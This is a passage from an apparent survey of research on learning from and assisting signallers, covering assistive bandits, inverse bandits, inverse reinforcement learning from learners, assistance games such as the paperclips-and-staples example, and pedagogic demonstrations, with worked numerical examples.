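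A correlation of this size means that a straight line accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in regret among these signallers. For 12 independent cases, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.46 to −0.95. Most of these signallers are variants of two rules, so they are not independent and the real uncertainty is probably greater. Simulating many games makes the estimate for each signaller more precise but does not add kinds of signaller.

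The correlation also cannot separate the effect of information from the effects of other differences between the rules. A less random signaller may be easier to read and also have a better record of the arms. The observer also decides which arms the signaller learns about, so an observer that explores well could both increase the information in the signaller's actions and reduce the team's regret.

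The comparisons within each family are more persuasive because they change only the amount of randomness. Less random versions of both epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling tended to be easier to assist. Suppose the person has mostly had good days at the window but suggests the wall this morning. If they always pick the layout with the best record, the robot can infer that the wall's record is now at least as good. The robot can't rely on that inference if the person sometimes picks at random, because this suggestion may have been random.

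Thompson sampling has this problem in almost every round. A person who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the window is best will suggest it 60 per cent of the time, so a single suggestion is weak evidence about their belief. Chan and colleagues made the rule less random by having the signaller draw several plausible values for each arm and compare the averages. With more draws, the signaller comes closer to always choosing the arm with the highest estimate.

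The same pattern appears when the observer only watches. In the test where the observer estimated the payoffs from five choices, ignoring the choices would score 0. An observer with the correct model scored 0.95 for win-stay-lose-shift, 0.94 for the Gittins index, 0.49 for epsilon-greedy, 0.03 for the upper credible limit rule and 0.02 for Thompson sampling.

Randomness does harm only when it makes different experiences lead to the same suggestion. A person using win-stay-lose-shift picks at random after a bad day, but never picks the layout just used, so the robot can still tell from the suggestion whether the day was good or bad. A person who always suggests the window is predictable, but their suggestions reveal nothing about how their days went. A learner that has settled on one arm is almost as predictable, so Petriconi and colleagues get little information from its later choices.

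For signallers who already know their reward, some randomness can even help. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that in some choices between two actions, a perfectly rational signaller reveals nothing while a noisily optimal one reveals the reward function completely. Mistakes become rarer as the gap in reward grows, so their frequency shows the size of the gap. But the proof concerns the information in the exact choice probabilities, which an observer might need a great many choices to estimate.

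Planning mistakes can be informative too. *Human irrationality* simulates a driver merging into traffic under four possible reward functions, so the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four and revealed about 0.01 bits. One who planned only three steps ahead revealed about 1 bit by driving off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough and merging normally otherwise.

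The 2021 paper also tested eight kinds of bias in small, randomly generated decision problems. For seven of them, at least one strength of bias made the signaller more informative than a rational one, if the observer had the correct model. These signallers were not trying to inform anyone, and their mistakes could be harmful, as with the driver who left the road. An observer can use the extra information to help only if it can act before the damage is done.

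### When the signaller's choice takes effect

Suggestions in the assistive bandit don't directly affect the reward because the observer makes the final choice, but Chan and colleagues also tested two arrangements in which the signaller's choices earn rewards directly. In the turn-taking version, the signaller and the observer alternate, so the observer has to act in early rounds, when it knows little, and the signaller has to act in late rounds, even if the observer has already found the best arm.

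In the earlier example, the window gives a good day 80 per cent of the time and the wall 40 per cent. If the robot has worked out that the window is better and uses it on all its turns, a person following win-stay-lose-shift will still move to the wall after a bad day, which happens before 20 per cent of their turns. Each move loses 0.4 units on average, so the team loses an average of 0.08 units on each of the person's turns, or 0.04 a day. This is less than the 0.1 a day that the person would lose alone, but it doesn't shrink over time.

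The robot also receives less information. When the person chooses a layout, they react only to the latest day, which is always one when the robot chose. The results of the person's own choices therefore never affect their later choices, so the robot learns about only half of the rewards.

In the preemptive version, the observer starts each round by either pulling an arm or letting the signaller pull one. It sees the signaller's choice only if it lets the signaller act, so each observation may use up a round on a poor arm. But the observer can stop giving rounds to the signaller once it knows enough, whereas in turn-taking the signaller keeps acting to the end.

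Assistance still reduced regret for epsilon-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift and upper credible limit signallers in both versions. Win-stay-lose-shift became less attractive because its needless switches now hurt performance. More informative and less random signallers were still easier to help.

In the preemptive version, the trained observers developed a three-stage pattern when they worked with epsilon-greedy learners:

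1. **Explore.** The observer pulls the arms about equally often, so that the signaller can learn what each one pays.
2. **Observe.** It lets the signaller choose for a few rounds and sees which arm they prefer.
3. **Exploit.** It pulls that arm for the remaining rounds.

In the first, exploring stage, the observer spends rounds on arms that may be poor without learning anything itself. The benefit comes later, when the signaller's choice reflects all the rewards the signaller has seen. An epsilon-greedy signaller picks the arm with the best record 92.5 per cent of the time, counting random picks that land on it, so the observer can usually identify that arm after seeing a few choices. The exploring stage did not appear when the observer trained with a signaller who already knew the payoffs.

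This plan depends on the signaller's memory. A person who follows win-stay-lose-shift reacts only to the previous day's result, so even after 20 days of exploration their next choice would reveal only that one result. Their suggestions are easy to interpret when the robot sees one every day, but poorly suited to an arrangement in which it can see only a few.

Signalling through real actions requires a smaller sacrifice when the signaller has many similar actions to choose from. In *Coordinating the Unknown Lipschitz Constant in Multiplayer Bandits*, Parada, Zhao and Chang (2026) consider players who choose from a continuous range and can see one another's actions but not rewards. The players divide the range into regions and try each region a fixed number of times. Each player uses its last try in a region to encode the average reward it found there. With two players and 100 tries per region,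 each player gives up one observation in each region and gains the benefit of 99 from its partner.

Parada and colleagues point out that a player with a short list of actions cannot send such a message without distorting its own learning. A person with four desk layouts, for example, would have to use some of them as symbols, regardless of how good they were to work at. The advantage of the continuous method has also only been shown in theory so far, because their simulations gave the players the pooled rewards directly instead of having them exchange signals.

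A code agreed in advance can also be worth using when there are only a few actions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the signaller knows its current preference and acts first. The observer sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward that depends on the two actions and the preference. Unlike in the assistive bandit, the observer also sees the reward. Preferences may change from round to round, so the two players need a shared understanding of how the observer should respond to each action.

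Without a code, the observer has to find good responses by trial and error, and the bound on the team's regret after T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4). A code lets the signaller announce a new set of responses through a string of actions, which reduces the bound's growth to roughly T^(1/2). If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 1,000 without a code and 100 with one. If each player has four actions, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible sets of responses, and a string of four actions can identify any one of them. The signaller's algorithm rarely changes its plan, which limits the number of rounds it uses for these messages.

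The regret in this result is measured against 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the reward from the best fixed pair of strategies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction in general, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Researchers do not yet know whether a team can achieve the T^(1/2) rate without agreeing on a code first.

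### Visible outcomes and risk-averse signallers

The original assistive bandit leaves out much of what real assistance involves. Each arm's average reward is fixed, and simple programs take the place of people. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the setting to tasks where the situation changes from step to step, but their observer predicts the learner's preferences without assisting.

In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021), the observer sees what kind of outcome each pull produced, but not how much the signaller valued it. A robot might see, for instance, that a desk layout led to a stiff neck, an ordinary day or an unusually productive one. It would then know how often each layout led to each outcome, and would only need to learn how the person valued the three.

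The signaller is a learner with biases from prospect theory, an account of how people judge risky choices. It gives losses more weight than gains of the same size, and overweights small probabilities. It also sees less difference between two large rewards than between two small ones that are equally far apart. The observer knows the exact form of these biases. It searches for outcome values that would explain the signaller's past choices, removes the distortion from those values, and then pulls the arm that looks best.

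Koller and colleagues tested this in two bandits with two arms each, over 300 games of 300 rounds.

| Player | Average return when the risky arm was better | Average return when the safe arm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse signaller alone | 81.98 | 161.41 |
| Signaller with observer | 84.12 | 159.18 |
| Unbiased learner alone | 100.44 | 155.94 |

When the risky arm was better, the observer closed only about 12 per cent of the gap between the biased and unbiased learners, and the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). When the safe arm was better, the signaller's caution helped, and the observer's correction reduced the return by a small but significant amount. Koller and colleagues count the move towards the unbiased learner as a success in both cases, though the correction was useful to the signaller only when the risky arm was better. They leave open whether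 an observer could preserve the caution when it helps.

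## What a learner reveals without trying to signal

A deliberate signal is worth a sacrifice only if it gives the observer information that ordinary behaviour would not. Abdel Sadek and colleagues examine how much ordinary behaviour reveals when the signaller is still learning. Their observer only watches and must estimate the reward function in every round. In one of their examples, a service recommends films to a person who is still finding out which genres they enjoy.

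### Two learners and three measures of error

What the observer can infer depends on how the learner behaves, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two possibilities. A no-regret learner may use any method whose average regret per round falls towards zero. This means that its total regret after T rounds is at most f(T), where f(T) grows more slowly than T.

The other kind, which we can call a noisy learner, applies the noisily optimal rule to its own improving estimates of the rewards. Because β stays fixed, it keeps making mistakes even when it knows the rewards, so its average regret settles above zero.

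There are also several ways to score the observer. Suppose the window is worth 0.9 a day and the wall 0.8, but the robot estimates 1 and 0. If we count only the reward lost by acting on the estimate, the error is zero, because the window still looks best. If we count the largest error in any single reward, it is 0.8. An intermediate measure compares the choice probabilities under the two sets of rewards. At β = 2, a noisy chooser would pick the window 55 per cent of the time under the true rewards and 88 per cent under the robot's estimates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match.

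They add up the error over all rounds and ask whether the average can fall to zero.

| What the observer has to get right | No-regret learner | Noisy learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Proved possible | Conjectured |
| The choice probabilities | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The reward of every action, up to a constant | Impossible in general | Proved possible |

### Copying the last choice

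The observer can find good actions just by copying a no-regret learner. On day 1 the robot picks any layout as its guess at the best one. On each later day it guesses the layout the person used the day before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first guess falls short of the best layout by at most 1, and each later guess falls short by as much as the person did a day earlier. The robot's total error is therefore at most 1 + f(T).

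In tasks with several states, the observer copies the learner's last action in the same state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T). An observer that has to give a single answer at the end can pick the learner's most common action. For example, a person with four layouts and a total regret of 20 over 400 days must have used one layout on at least 100 days, so that layout is at most 20 / 100 = 0.2 a day worse than the best.

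The observer doesn't need to know the learner's method, but it repeats every experiment a day late and never names a layout that the person hasn't tried. Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, go further in a setting where the available options change each round and the reward is a weighted sum of each option's features. Their observer discards the learner's early choices, then looks for the weights that reproduce as many of the later ones as possible. They assume that after the early period, the learner picks a wrong option less than half the time in any situation.

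The observer can then choose well among options that the learner never faced. Its expected loss shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds, the same rate as for a learner that sees the rewards. But the observer still can't distinguish between weights that rank the options in the same order.

### How the size of a preference stays hidden

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the impossibility results with a learner that always plays the same action. Suppose a person uses the window every day from the start. They have no regret if the window is worth 1 and the wall 0, and none if both are worth 0.5. The robot sees the same choices in both cases, so it must give the same estimates. The two sets of rewards differ by 0.5 on each layout, so in one of the cases the robot will be wrong by at least 0.25 a day, and its total error will grow in proportion to the number of days.

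Even a person who doesn't start with the best layout may make choices that don't reveal how much better it is. Suppose each layout's reward stays the same from day to day, and the person tries the wall on day 1, the window on day 2, and then keeps the better one. If the window is better, the person makes the same choices whether the gap in reward is 0.1 or 0.8.

A noisy learner with β = 2 behaves differently in the two cases. The table compares the two people over 100 days, assuming for now that the noisy learner knows the rewards from the start.

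| | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient learner: days at the window | 99 | 99 |
| Efficient learner: total regret | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Noisy learner: average days at the window | 55 | 83 |
| Noisy learner: average total regret | 4.5 | 13.4 |

As in the earlier desk example, the observer can recover the gap by taking the logarithm of the ratio between the noisy learner's choice counts and dividing by β. For 83 days at the window and 17 at the wall, this gives ln(83 / 17) / 2, or about 0.79. For 55 and 45 days, it gives 0.10. The noisy learner reveals the gap because they keep returning to the worse layout, which also causes them far more regret than the efficient learner has.

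In the full model, the learner starts with wrong estimates, so the observer's error comes from these as well as from chance variation in the counts. Suppose the true gap is 0.8, but the person regards the layouts as equal for the first 20 days. An observer using the average frequencies would estimate a gap of about 0.59 after 100 days. After 1,000 days the estimate would be 0.78, because the early choices make up a smaller share of the total. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's total estimation error grows as the square root of T, the observer's total error grows at the same rate, apart from a logarithmic factor.

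The guarantee holds only if the observer knows β, and it counts errors only after the learner has tried every action, which may take a long time if there are many. The bound also grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the learner's rarest choice. If the person picks one layout once in 3,000 days, the bound is about 3,000 times looser than the frequencies alone would suggest.

For the other two measures, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that a noisy learner allows a total error of order β√(nT), where n is the number of actions. They conjecture a similar bound for tasks with several states. When there is only one state, a weaker result for the best action follows from their theorem. If every estimated reward is within 0.1 of the truth, the action that looks best is at most 0.2 worse than the best one, so an observer that learns the rewards also learns to choose well. The conjectured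 bound would be stronger because it would cover the early rounds and not get worse when some choices are rare.

### When exploration reveals the gap

The impossibility results apply to an observer that knows only that the learner's average regret vanishes. Guo and colleagues show that an observer that knows the learner's method can sometimes do much better. They study "inverse bandits", in which an observer estimates the average payoffs from a single sequence of pulls.

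One of their learners uses successive elimination. It tries all the remaining arms in turn and drops an arm when its average reward falls below the highest average by more than a certain margin, which narrows as the learner gathers data. The learner therefore drops worse arms earlier, and an observer that knows the margin can use the time of the drop to estimate the gap between that arm and the best one. In Guo and colleagues' standard version with 1,000 rounds, an arm dropped after 100 tries is about 0.74 worse than the best, and one dropped after 400 tries is about 0.37 worse. An observer that doesn't know the constant that scales the margin can still work out that the first gap is twice the second.

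A similar calculation works for learners that use upper confidence bounds, which favour arms with high optimistic estimates. Guo and colleagues tried it on simulated searches for the best way to charge a battery. The observer used only the order of the tests to estimate how long batteries would last under each charging method, and its estimates improved as the search went on. *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem for a learner that eliminates options in phases, and is aimed at cases with many options and little data.

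Knowing the method doesn't help if the method doesn't depend on the size of the gap. A learner might pull arms at random for the first 100 of 1,000 rounds and then commit to the one with the best record. This strategy has vanishing average regret when the exploring period grows suitably with the length of the game, but the learner commits at the same round whatever the gap.

Guo and colleagues prove that, even with a cooperative method, the error in an arm's estimated payoff can't shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of times the learner pulls it. An observer that saw the rewards would face the same limit. With two arms, quadrupling the learner's regret roughly halves the error. An efficient learner's pulls of a bad arm grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, so quadrupling them means extending a game from 1,000 rounds to 1,000⁴, or a trillion.

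Petriconi and colleagues extend the idea to learners that choose at random according to their current beliefs, such as Thompson samplers. For some of these learners, an observer that knew the exact choice probabilities, the learner's initial uncertainty and the amount of noise in the rewards could recover the believed gaps exactly. In practice, the observer has to estimate the probabilities from how often the learner makes each choice. One solution is for the learner to keep its probabilities fixed for a batch of rounds (500 to 2,000 in their simulations). Larger batches give better estimates but make the learner slower to respond to what it has found.

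Which choices are useful thus depends on what the observer wants to know. Kong and colleagues discard the exploring period because it obscures the best option, but that period gives Guo and colleagues nearly all their evidence about how much worse the other options are.

### Inferring reward from successive improvements

Earlier work on learners in multi-step tasks looked at how one policy turned into the next. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) introduced the problem with Bob, who watches Alice learn a board game whose rules nobody can explain to him in French. The question is whether Bob could work out the rules from her progress and then beat her.

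If each of the learner's new policies is noisily optimal given the long-run values of actions under the old one, an action that becomes much more common must have had a high value. Under this assumption, an observer that knows two successive policies exactly, how actions change the state, the discount on later rewards and the noise level can calculate a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. The only thing it cannot determine is how the reward is divided between successive steps.

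In a small grid world, Jacq and colleagues gave their observer a random policy that scored −19.7 and an improved one that scored 0.72. An agent trained on the reward the observer inferred scored 5.68, the maximum. In a harder test, the observer saw only 1,000 state-action pairs after each of the learner's updates. It outscored the learner for three of four learning methods and scored slightly lower for the fourth, 3.65 to the learner's 3.99.

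People's performance doesn't always improve from one attempt to the next. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, therefore assume only that the learner adjusts its policy in the direction that would most increase its expected reward, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the observer sees the policy's parameters, the gradients and the size of each step, it can find the weights by ordinary regression. Otherwise it must estimate these quantities from behaviour sampled under each successive policy. In their grid world, this method recovered the reward from four kinds of learner, including some that did not follow gradients, while Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the policy-gradient learner.

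Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, represent the reward with a neural network, so they don't need known features. Their observer must see every state and action and know the learner's step size, which has to be small. The policy then changes slowly, so the observer can pool neighbouring episodes as if they came from one policy, though pooling too many would mix different policies. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) focuses more on how a learner's behaviour changes over time than on the final reward.

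These methods avoid the impossibility results by assuming a particular way of learning. If the assumption is wrong, the inferred reward may be wrong too, as the policy-gradient learner shows.

### What a deliberate signal could add

If the observer only needs to choose well in the long run, and the learner's average regret vanishes, a signal doesn't improve the final result. It could still help the observer get there sooner. But an observer who simply copies the learner has a total regret of at most 1 + f(T), so no signal can reduce regret by more than that, and this limit is smaller when the learner is better.

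A signal is more useful when the observer needs to know how much the learner prefers one action to another, but the observer can also learn this in other ways. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the observer pay a no-regret learner to take particular actions. The observer keeps adjusting the payments to make the learner's total reward as low as possible, rather than raising the payment for the worse action until the learner switches. Past payments continue to affect the learner's choices, so that switch may come late. On average, the adjusted payments come to cancel the differences in value between actions. If the window is worth 0.8 more than the wall, the robot ends up paying about 0.8 more for the wall. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

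A signaller that knows the gap could report it with a much smaller loss. Three days allow eight sequences of window and wall, so the person and the robot could agree that each sequence stands for one of eight ranges: 0 to 0.125, 0.125 to 0.25, and so on up to 1. They can assign the sequences with the most wall days to the smallest gaps, where a day at the wall loses least. Reporting a gap of 0.8 then takes one day at the wall and loses 0.8 units, and reporting any gap loses at most 1 unit. The robot learns the gap to within about 0.06. The noisy learner in the table gives up 13.4 units over 100 days, and the robot's estimate is still typically off by about 0.13.

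The advantage is smaller when rewards vary from day to day. An efficient learner stops using the wall after relatively few tries, so they have only a rough estimate of the gap to report. They would have to spend more days at the wall to give the robot a better estimate.

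## When giving up reward to inform a partner pays

A signaller who already knows their reward function doesn't need to explore, so if they deliberately pass over their best option, they do it to inform their partner. They lose reward immediately and gain only if the partner later acts better as a result.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the game now usually called an assistance game, in which the human is the signaller and the robot is the observer.

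1. Chance picks a starting state of the world and a number or list of numbers, θ, that fixes the human's reward function. Both players know how likely each value of θ is, but only the human sees which one came up.
2. Both players see the current state, and each chooses an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. Each sees what the other did.
4. The world moves to a new state and the players choose again. Later rewards may count for less than earlier ones.

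Saying that the robot receives the reward means only that the reward counts as its score. The robot's policy can use the states and actions it has seen, but not the rewards, because they might reveal θ.

The robot should serve the human's tastes without adopting them, so if a person wants coffee in the morning, it should learn to bring them coffee rather than to want coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use coffee to show why efficient behaviour can be a poor way to teach. Someone who makes a cup as quickly as possible never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the robot is watching this kind of efficient behaviour, an assumption they call "demonstration by expert".

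In an assistance game, the human has a reason to teach because they also receive the reward from the robot's later actions. The value of an action is the reward it earns now plus the later reward it leads to, including any gain from better choices by the robot, so there is no need to add a separate bonus for teaching. In Ho and colleagues' model of showing, the signaller wants the observer to be confident of the true reward, whereas in an assistance game extra confidence matters only if it changes what the robot does.

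### What the robot needs to remember

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that bases its actions only on the current state and its current belief about θ can do as well as one that uses the full history. Suppose the robot at the desk assumes β = 2 and has seen the person choose the window three times and the wall twice. Each wall choice cancels one window choice, so the robot's belief is 0.88, the same as after a single window choice, and it faces the same decision in both cases.

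The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who directs both players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this idea from *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012), which includes a small example with two controllers. Each controller sees one shared bit and one private bit, then chooses 0 or 1. A controller can see four combinations of bits, so it has 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies, and there are 256 pairs of strategies. A coordinator who sees the shared bit can instead give each controller a rule for using its private bit. Each controller has four possible rules, so there are 16 pairs of rules. The coordinator can find the best pair for each value of the shared bit separately, so it has to evaluate only 32 pairs to find a strategy as good as the best of the 256.

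In an assistance game, both players see the states and actions, and only θ is private to the human. The coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "sit by the window if you prefer it, and otherwise by the wall". It never sees θ, so its belief about θ is the same as the robot's. Future rewards depend only on the state, θ and what the players do from now on, so two histories that end in the same state and belief allow the same expected future rewards. If the signaller were still learning, the robot's belief would also have to cover the signaller's private experiences.

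The human's best strategy also depends on what the robot believes, because there is no point in teaching a robot something it already knows.

Finding the best pair of strategies can still take a great deal of computing. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) describe a human and a robot who prepare either a sandwich or a soup. At each step, each can add bread, meat, tomato or nothing. With two recipes, the coordinator chooses among 4² rules for the human and 4 actions for the robot, which makes 64 combinations. With ten recipes, there would be more than four million.

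Malik and colleagues avoid this growth by relying on the human knowing everything relevant. For any plan the robot might follow, the planner can calculate the human's best reply directly, so it searches only over the robot's four actions. The method also works for a human who makes mistakes, provided the planner knows how the mistakes depend on the value of each action. In the larger games this made solvable, the simulated humans took some actions that were worse for the task but clearer as signals, and the robots earned more by reading them. These results are about planning for a known game. In 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithms with proven guarantees for players who must learn to cooperate as they go.

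### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example is small enough to solve by hand. The human makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot sees this choice, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each, which ends the game. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

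The robot will learn nothing more after the human's move, so it should choose the output with the highest average reward under its belief about θ. Here that means acting as if θ were equal to its average under that belief. Making 90 staples is worth 90(1 − θ), 90 paperclips is worth 90θ, and 50 of each is always worth 50, so the robot should make 50 of each if that average lies between 4/9 and 5/9.

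An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples when θ is below 0.5, two paperclips when it is above 0.5, and one of each when it is exactly 0.5. If a robot that expects such an expert sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

Now suppose θ is 0.49, so that the human likes staples very slightly better.

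| Human makes | Worth | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 and raises the value of the robot's output by 4.10.

To find out when this is worthwhile, we can compare the totals for any θ. Two staples lead to 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ). One of each always leads to 1 + 50 = 51. The totals are equal when

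92(1 − θ) = 51,

which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. The problem looks the same if paperclips and staples change places, so the upper threshold is 51/92, or about 0.554. The human should make one of each whenever θ lies between the two.

The robot has no reason to change its responses when the human adopts this strategy. One of each now means θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, but its average is still 0.5. Two staples now mean θ is below 41/92, with an average of about 0.22, so 90 staples is still the best reply. Neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

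A robot that knew θ would start making 50 of each at 4/9, or 0.444, slightly below the human's threshold of 0.446. Between these values, the human lets the robot make the wrong choice because correcting it would lose more reward than it gained. At θ = 0.445, for example, making one of each would reduce the reward from the human's own output by 0.11 and increase the reward from the robot's by only 0.05.

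This example proves Theorem 3 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that in some games, when a robot responds as well as possible to an expert, the human can do better by not behaving like an expert. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well rather than ones that earn the most reward.

The theorem shows only that such games exist, and the average gain in this one is small. We can calculate the gain by averaging the total reward over all values of θ, and compare it with that of a third strategy, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use only to illustrate the robot's inference.

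| Human makes one of each when θ is | Information about θ | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 (expert) | 1.00 bits | 69.00 |
| Between 41/92 and 51/92 | 1.39 bits | 69.27 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1.58 bits | 68.11 |

The most informative of these strategies earns the least. If θ is 0.35, making one of each narrows the robot's range for θ from a half to a third. But it also leads the robot to make 50 of each when the human would rather have 90 staples, so the total reward is 51 instead of 59.8.

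### Expert and instructive demonstrations

In larger tasks the human can't compare every possible strategy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer a shortcut for tasks where the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how close the robot is to each of several landmarks. The human chooses the path τ that maximises

θ · φ(τ) − η × ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) lists how much of each feature the path contains, and θ · φ(τ) is the path's reward. The list φ_θ gives the average amounts the robot would expect from someone whose true weights are θ. The last term is the squared distance between the two lists, and η sets how heavily this distance counts against the path.

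Suppose a person values each step at landmark A at 1 and each step at landmark B at 0.9. They have ten steps and start at A. Staying there earns 10, while spending six steps at A, one walking and three at B earns 8.7. The robot expects someone with these tastes to spend an average of 5.5 steps at A and 4.5 at B. The squared mismatch is 4.5² + 4.5² = 40.5 for staying at A and 0.5² + 1.5² = 2.5 for visiting both. With η = 0.1, staying scores 5.95 and visiting both scores 8.45, so the person gives up 1.3 units of reward to show that they like B as well.

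Strictly, the human should care about how much reward the robot will later lose through misunderstanding. Calculating this loss is computationally intensive, so the mismatch in features is used instead.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule in simulation on a grid. For the first half of the game, a simulated human steered the robot, starting from the middle of the map. The robot was then moved to a random place and acted alone. The reward depended on either 3 or 10 features, each tied to a known point on the map, with weights drawn at random between −1 and 1. For each number of features, they drew 500 sets of weights and tried both an expert and an instructive demonstration on each set.

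In the paper's example, the expert goes straight to the place with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns little besides where that place is. The instructive demonstration visits both areas of high reward, so the robot learns much more about the map.

Across the 500 sets, instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures: the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate, the error in the estimated rewards, and the difference between the paths predicted from the true and estimated rewards. On the last two measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer features are easier to teach.

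None of these measures subtracts the reward the human gave up during the demonstration. The experiment therefore shows that instructive demonstrations teach this robot better, but not how much the team gained overall. The robot also learned in a fixed way that the simulated human knew.

A follow-up experiment varied a parameter, similar to β, that sets how optimal the robot expects the human to be. The robot's regret was lowest at intermediate values. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfect behaviour cannot learn the size of a preference, as in the desk example. With two landmarks, a robot that assumes moderate noise expects more visits to B when B is worth more, so the human can show how much they like B by visiting it.

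### When the signal is free

Some signals require no loss of reward because the signaller has two equally good ways to do the task. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example with toy blocks. A human and a robot have stacked one block on another and will each add one more. The human wants either shape A, which needs two blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. Only the human knows which shape they want, and the human goes first. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1.

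Consider a literal robot, which assumes that the human acts as if nobody were watching. A human building A must put their block at the side. One building B can start with either block, so the robot expects them to choose the side half the time. If the robot begins with a probability of 0.2 for A and sees a block at the side, its new probability is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/3.

The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it puts a block on top and completes B instead of A. If the human puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and again completes B. Whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below 1/3, the human cannot get A, no matter how reliable the robot thinks the human's choices are.

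A pedagogic robot assumes that the human chooses actions to inform it. It expects someone who wants B to start with the top block, which is just as good for building B and avoids confusion. If the human starts with a block at the side, the robot therefore infers that the goal is A, and the team earns the full 2 units for either shape. Lazarski and Fisac call this "zero-cost pedagogy", meaning that the human can signal any goal and the team still earns as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

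Lazarski and Fisac prove that in games of this kind, a single round of reasoning about each other leads to the best possible pair of strategies. The human works out how a literal robot would respond to each action, and the real robot assumes that the human has done this. If the robot starts out doubtful that the human wants A, a literal robot that never made mistakes would build B whatever the human did, so a human who wanted A would have no reason to prefer either block. They therefore have the human imagine a robot that sometimes errs and is a little more likely to build A after seeing a block at the side. This gives a human who wants A a small preference for that block, which is enough for the real robot to infer that the human wants A. The benefit depends on the human choosing this way, since someone who wants B may start at the side out of habit.

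### Teaching a teammate which option is better

An agent can also give up reward to show a partner something about the world instead of its own tastes. Stone and Kraus (2010), in *To Teach or not to Teach?*, imagine an old robot that collects aluminium cans from two beaches. It tries each beach once a month, then keeps going to the one with the better average. Its owners can no longer reprogram it, so they build a second robot to help. The new robot knows the average yield of every beach and can also reach a third beach with a higher average. The robots take turns, and each sees where the other went and how many cans it found.

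The payoffs are therefore public, unlike those in an assistance game or an assistive bandit. The old robot adds the number of cans the new robot collects to its records, but infers nothing from the new robot's choice of beach. To teach it, the new robot must visit a beach that the old one can use and be lucky enough to find many cans there.

In bandit terms, a teacher can pull any of three arms, called best, good and poor. A learner can pull only the good and poor arms. It tries each once and then always pulls the one with the higher average reward so far. The teacher knows each arm's true average reward, how the learner chooses, and how many rounds are left. In each round the teacher pulls an arm and then the learner does, and they want to maximise their combined reward.

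Suppose the best, good and poor arms pay 10, 9 and 5 on average. The learner has tried its two arms once each, and by bad luck got 6 from the good arm and 7 from the poor one. With one round left, it is about to choose the poor arm. If the teacher pulls the best arm, the pair can expect 10 + 5 = 15. If the teacher pulls the good arm instead and gets more than 8, the good arm's average rises above 7 and the learner switches to it. If this happens 60 per cent of the time, the pair can expect 9 + 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 5 = 16.4. On average, the teacher gives up 1 unit and the learner gains 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

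With one round left, teaching pays when

best − good < (probability that the learner switches) × (good − poor),

where the names stand for the arms' true averages. Stone and Kraus report that teaching still pays in this example if the learner picks a random arm 1 per cent of the time.

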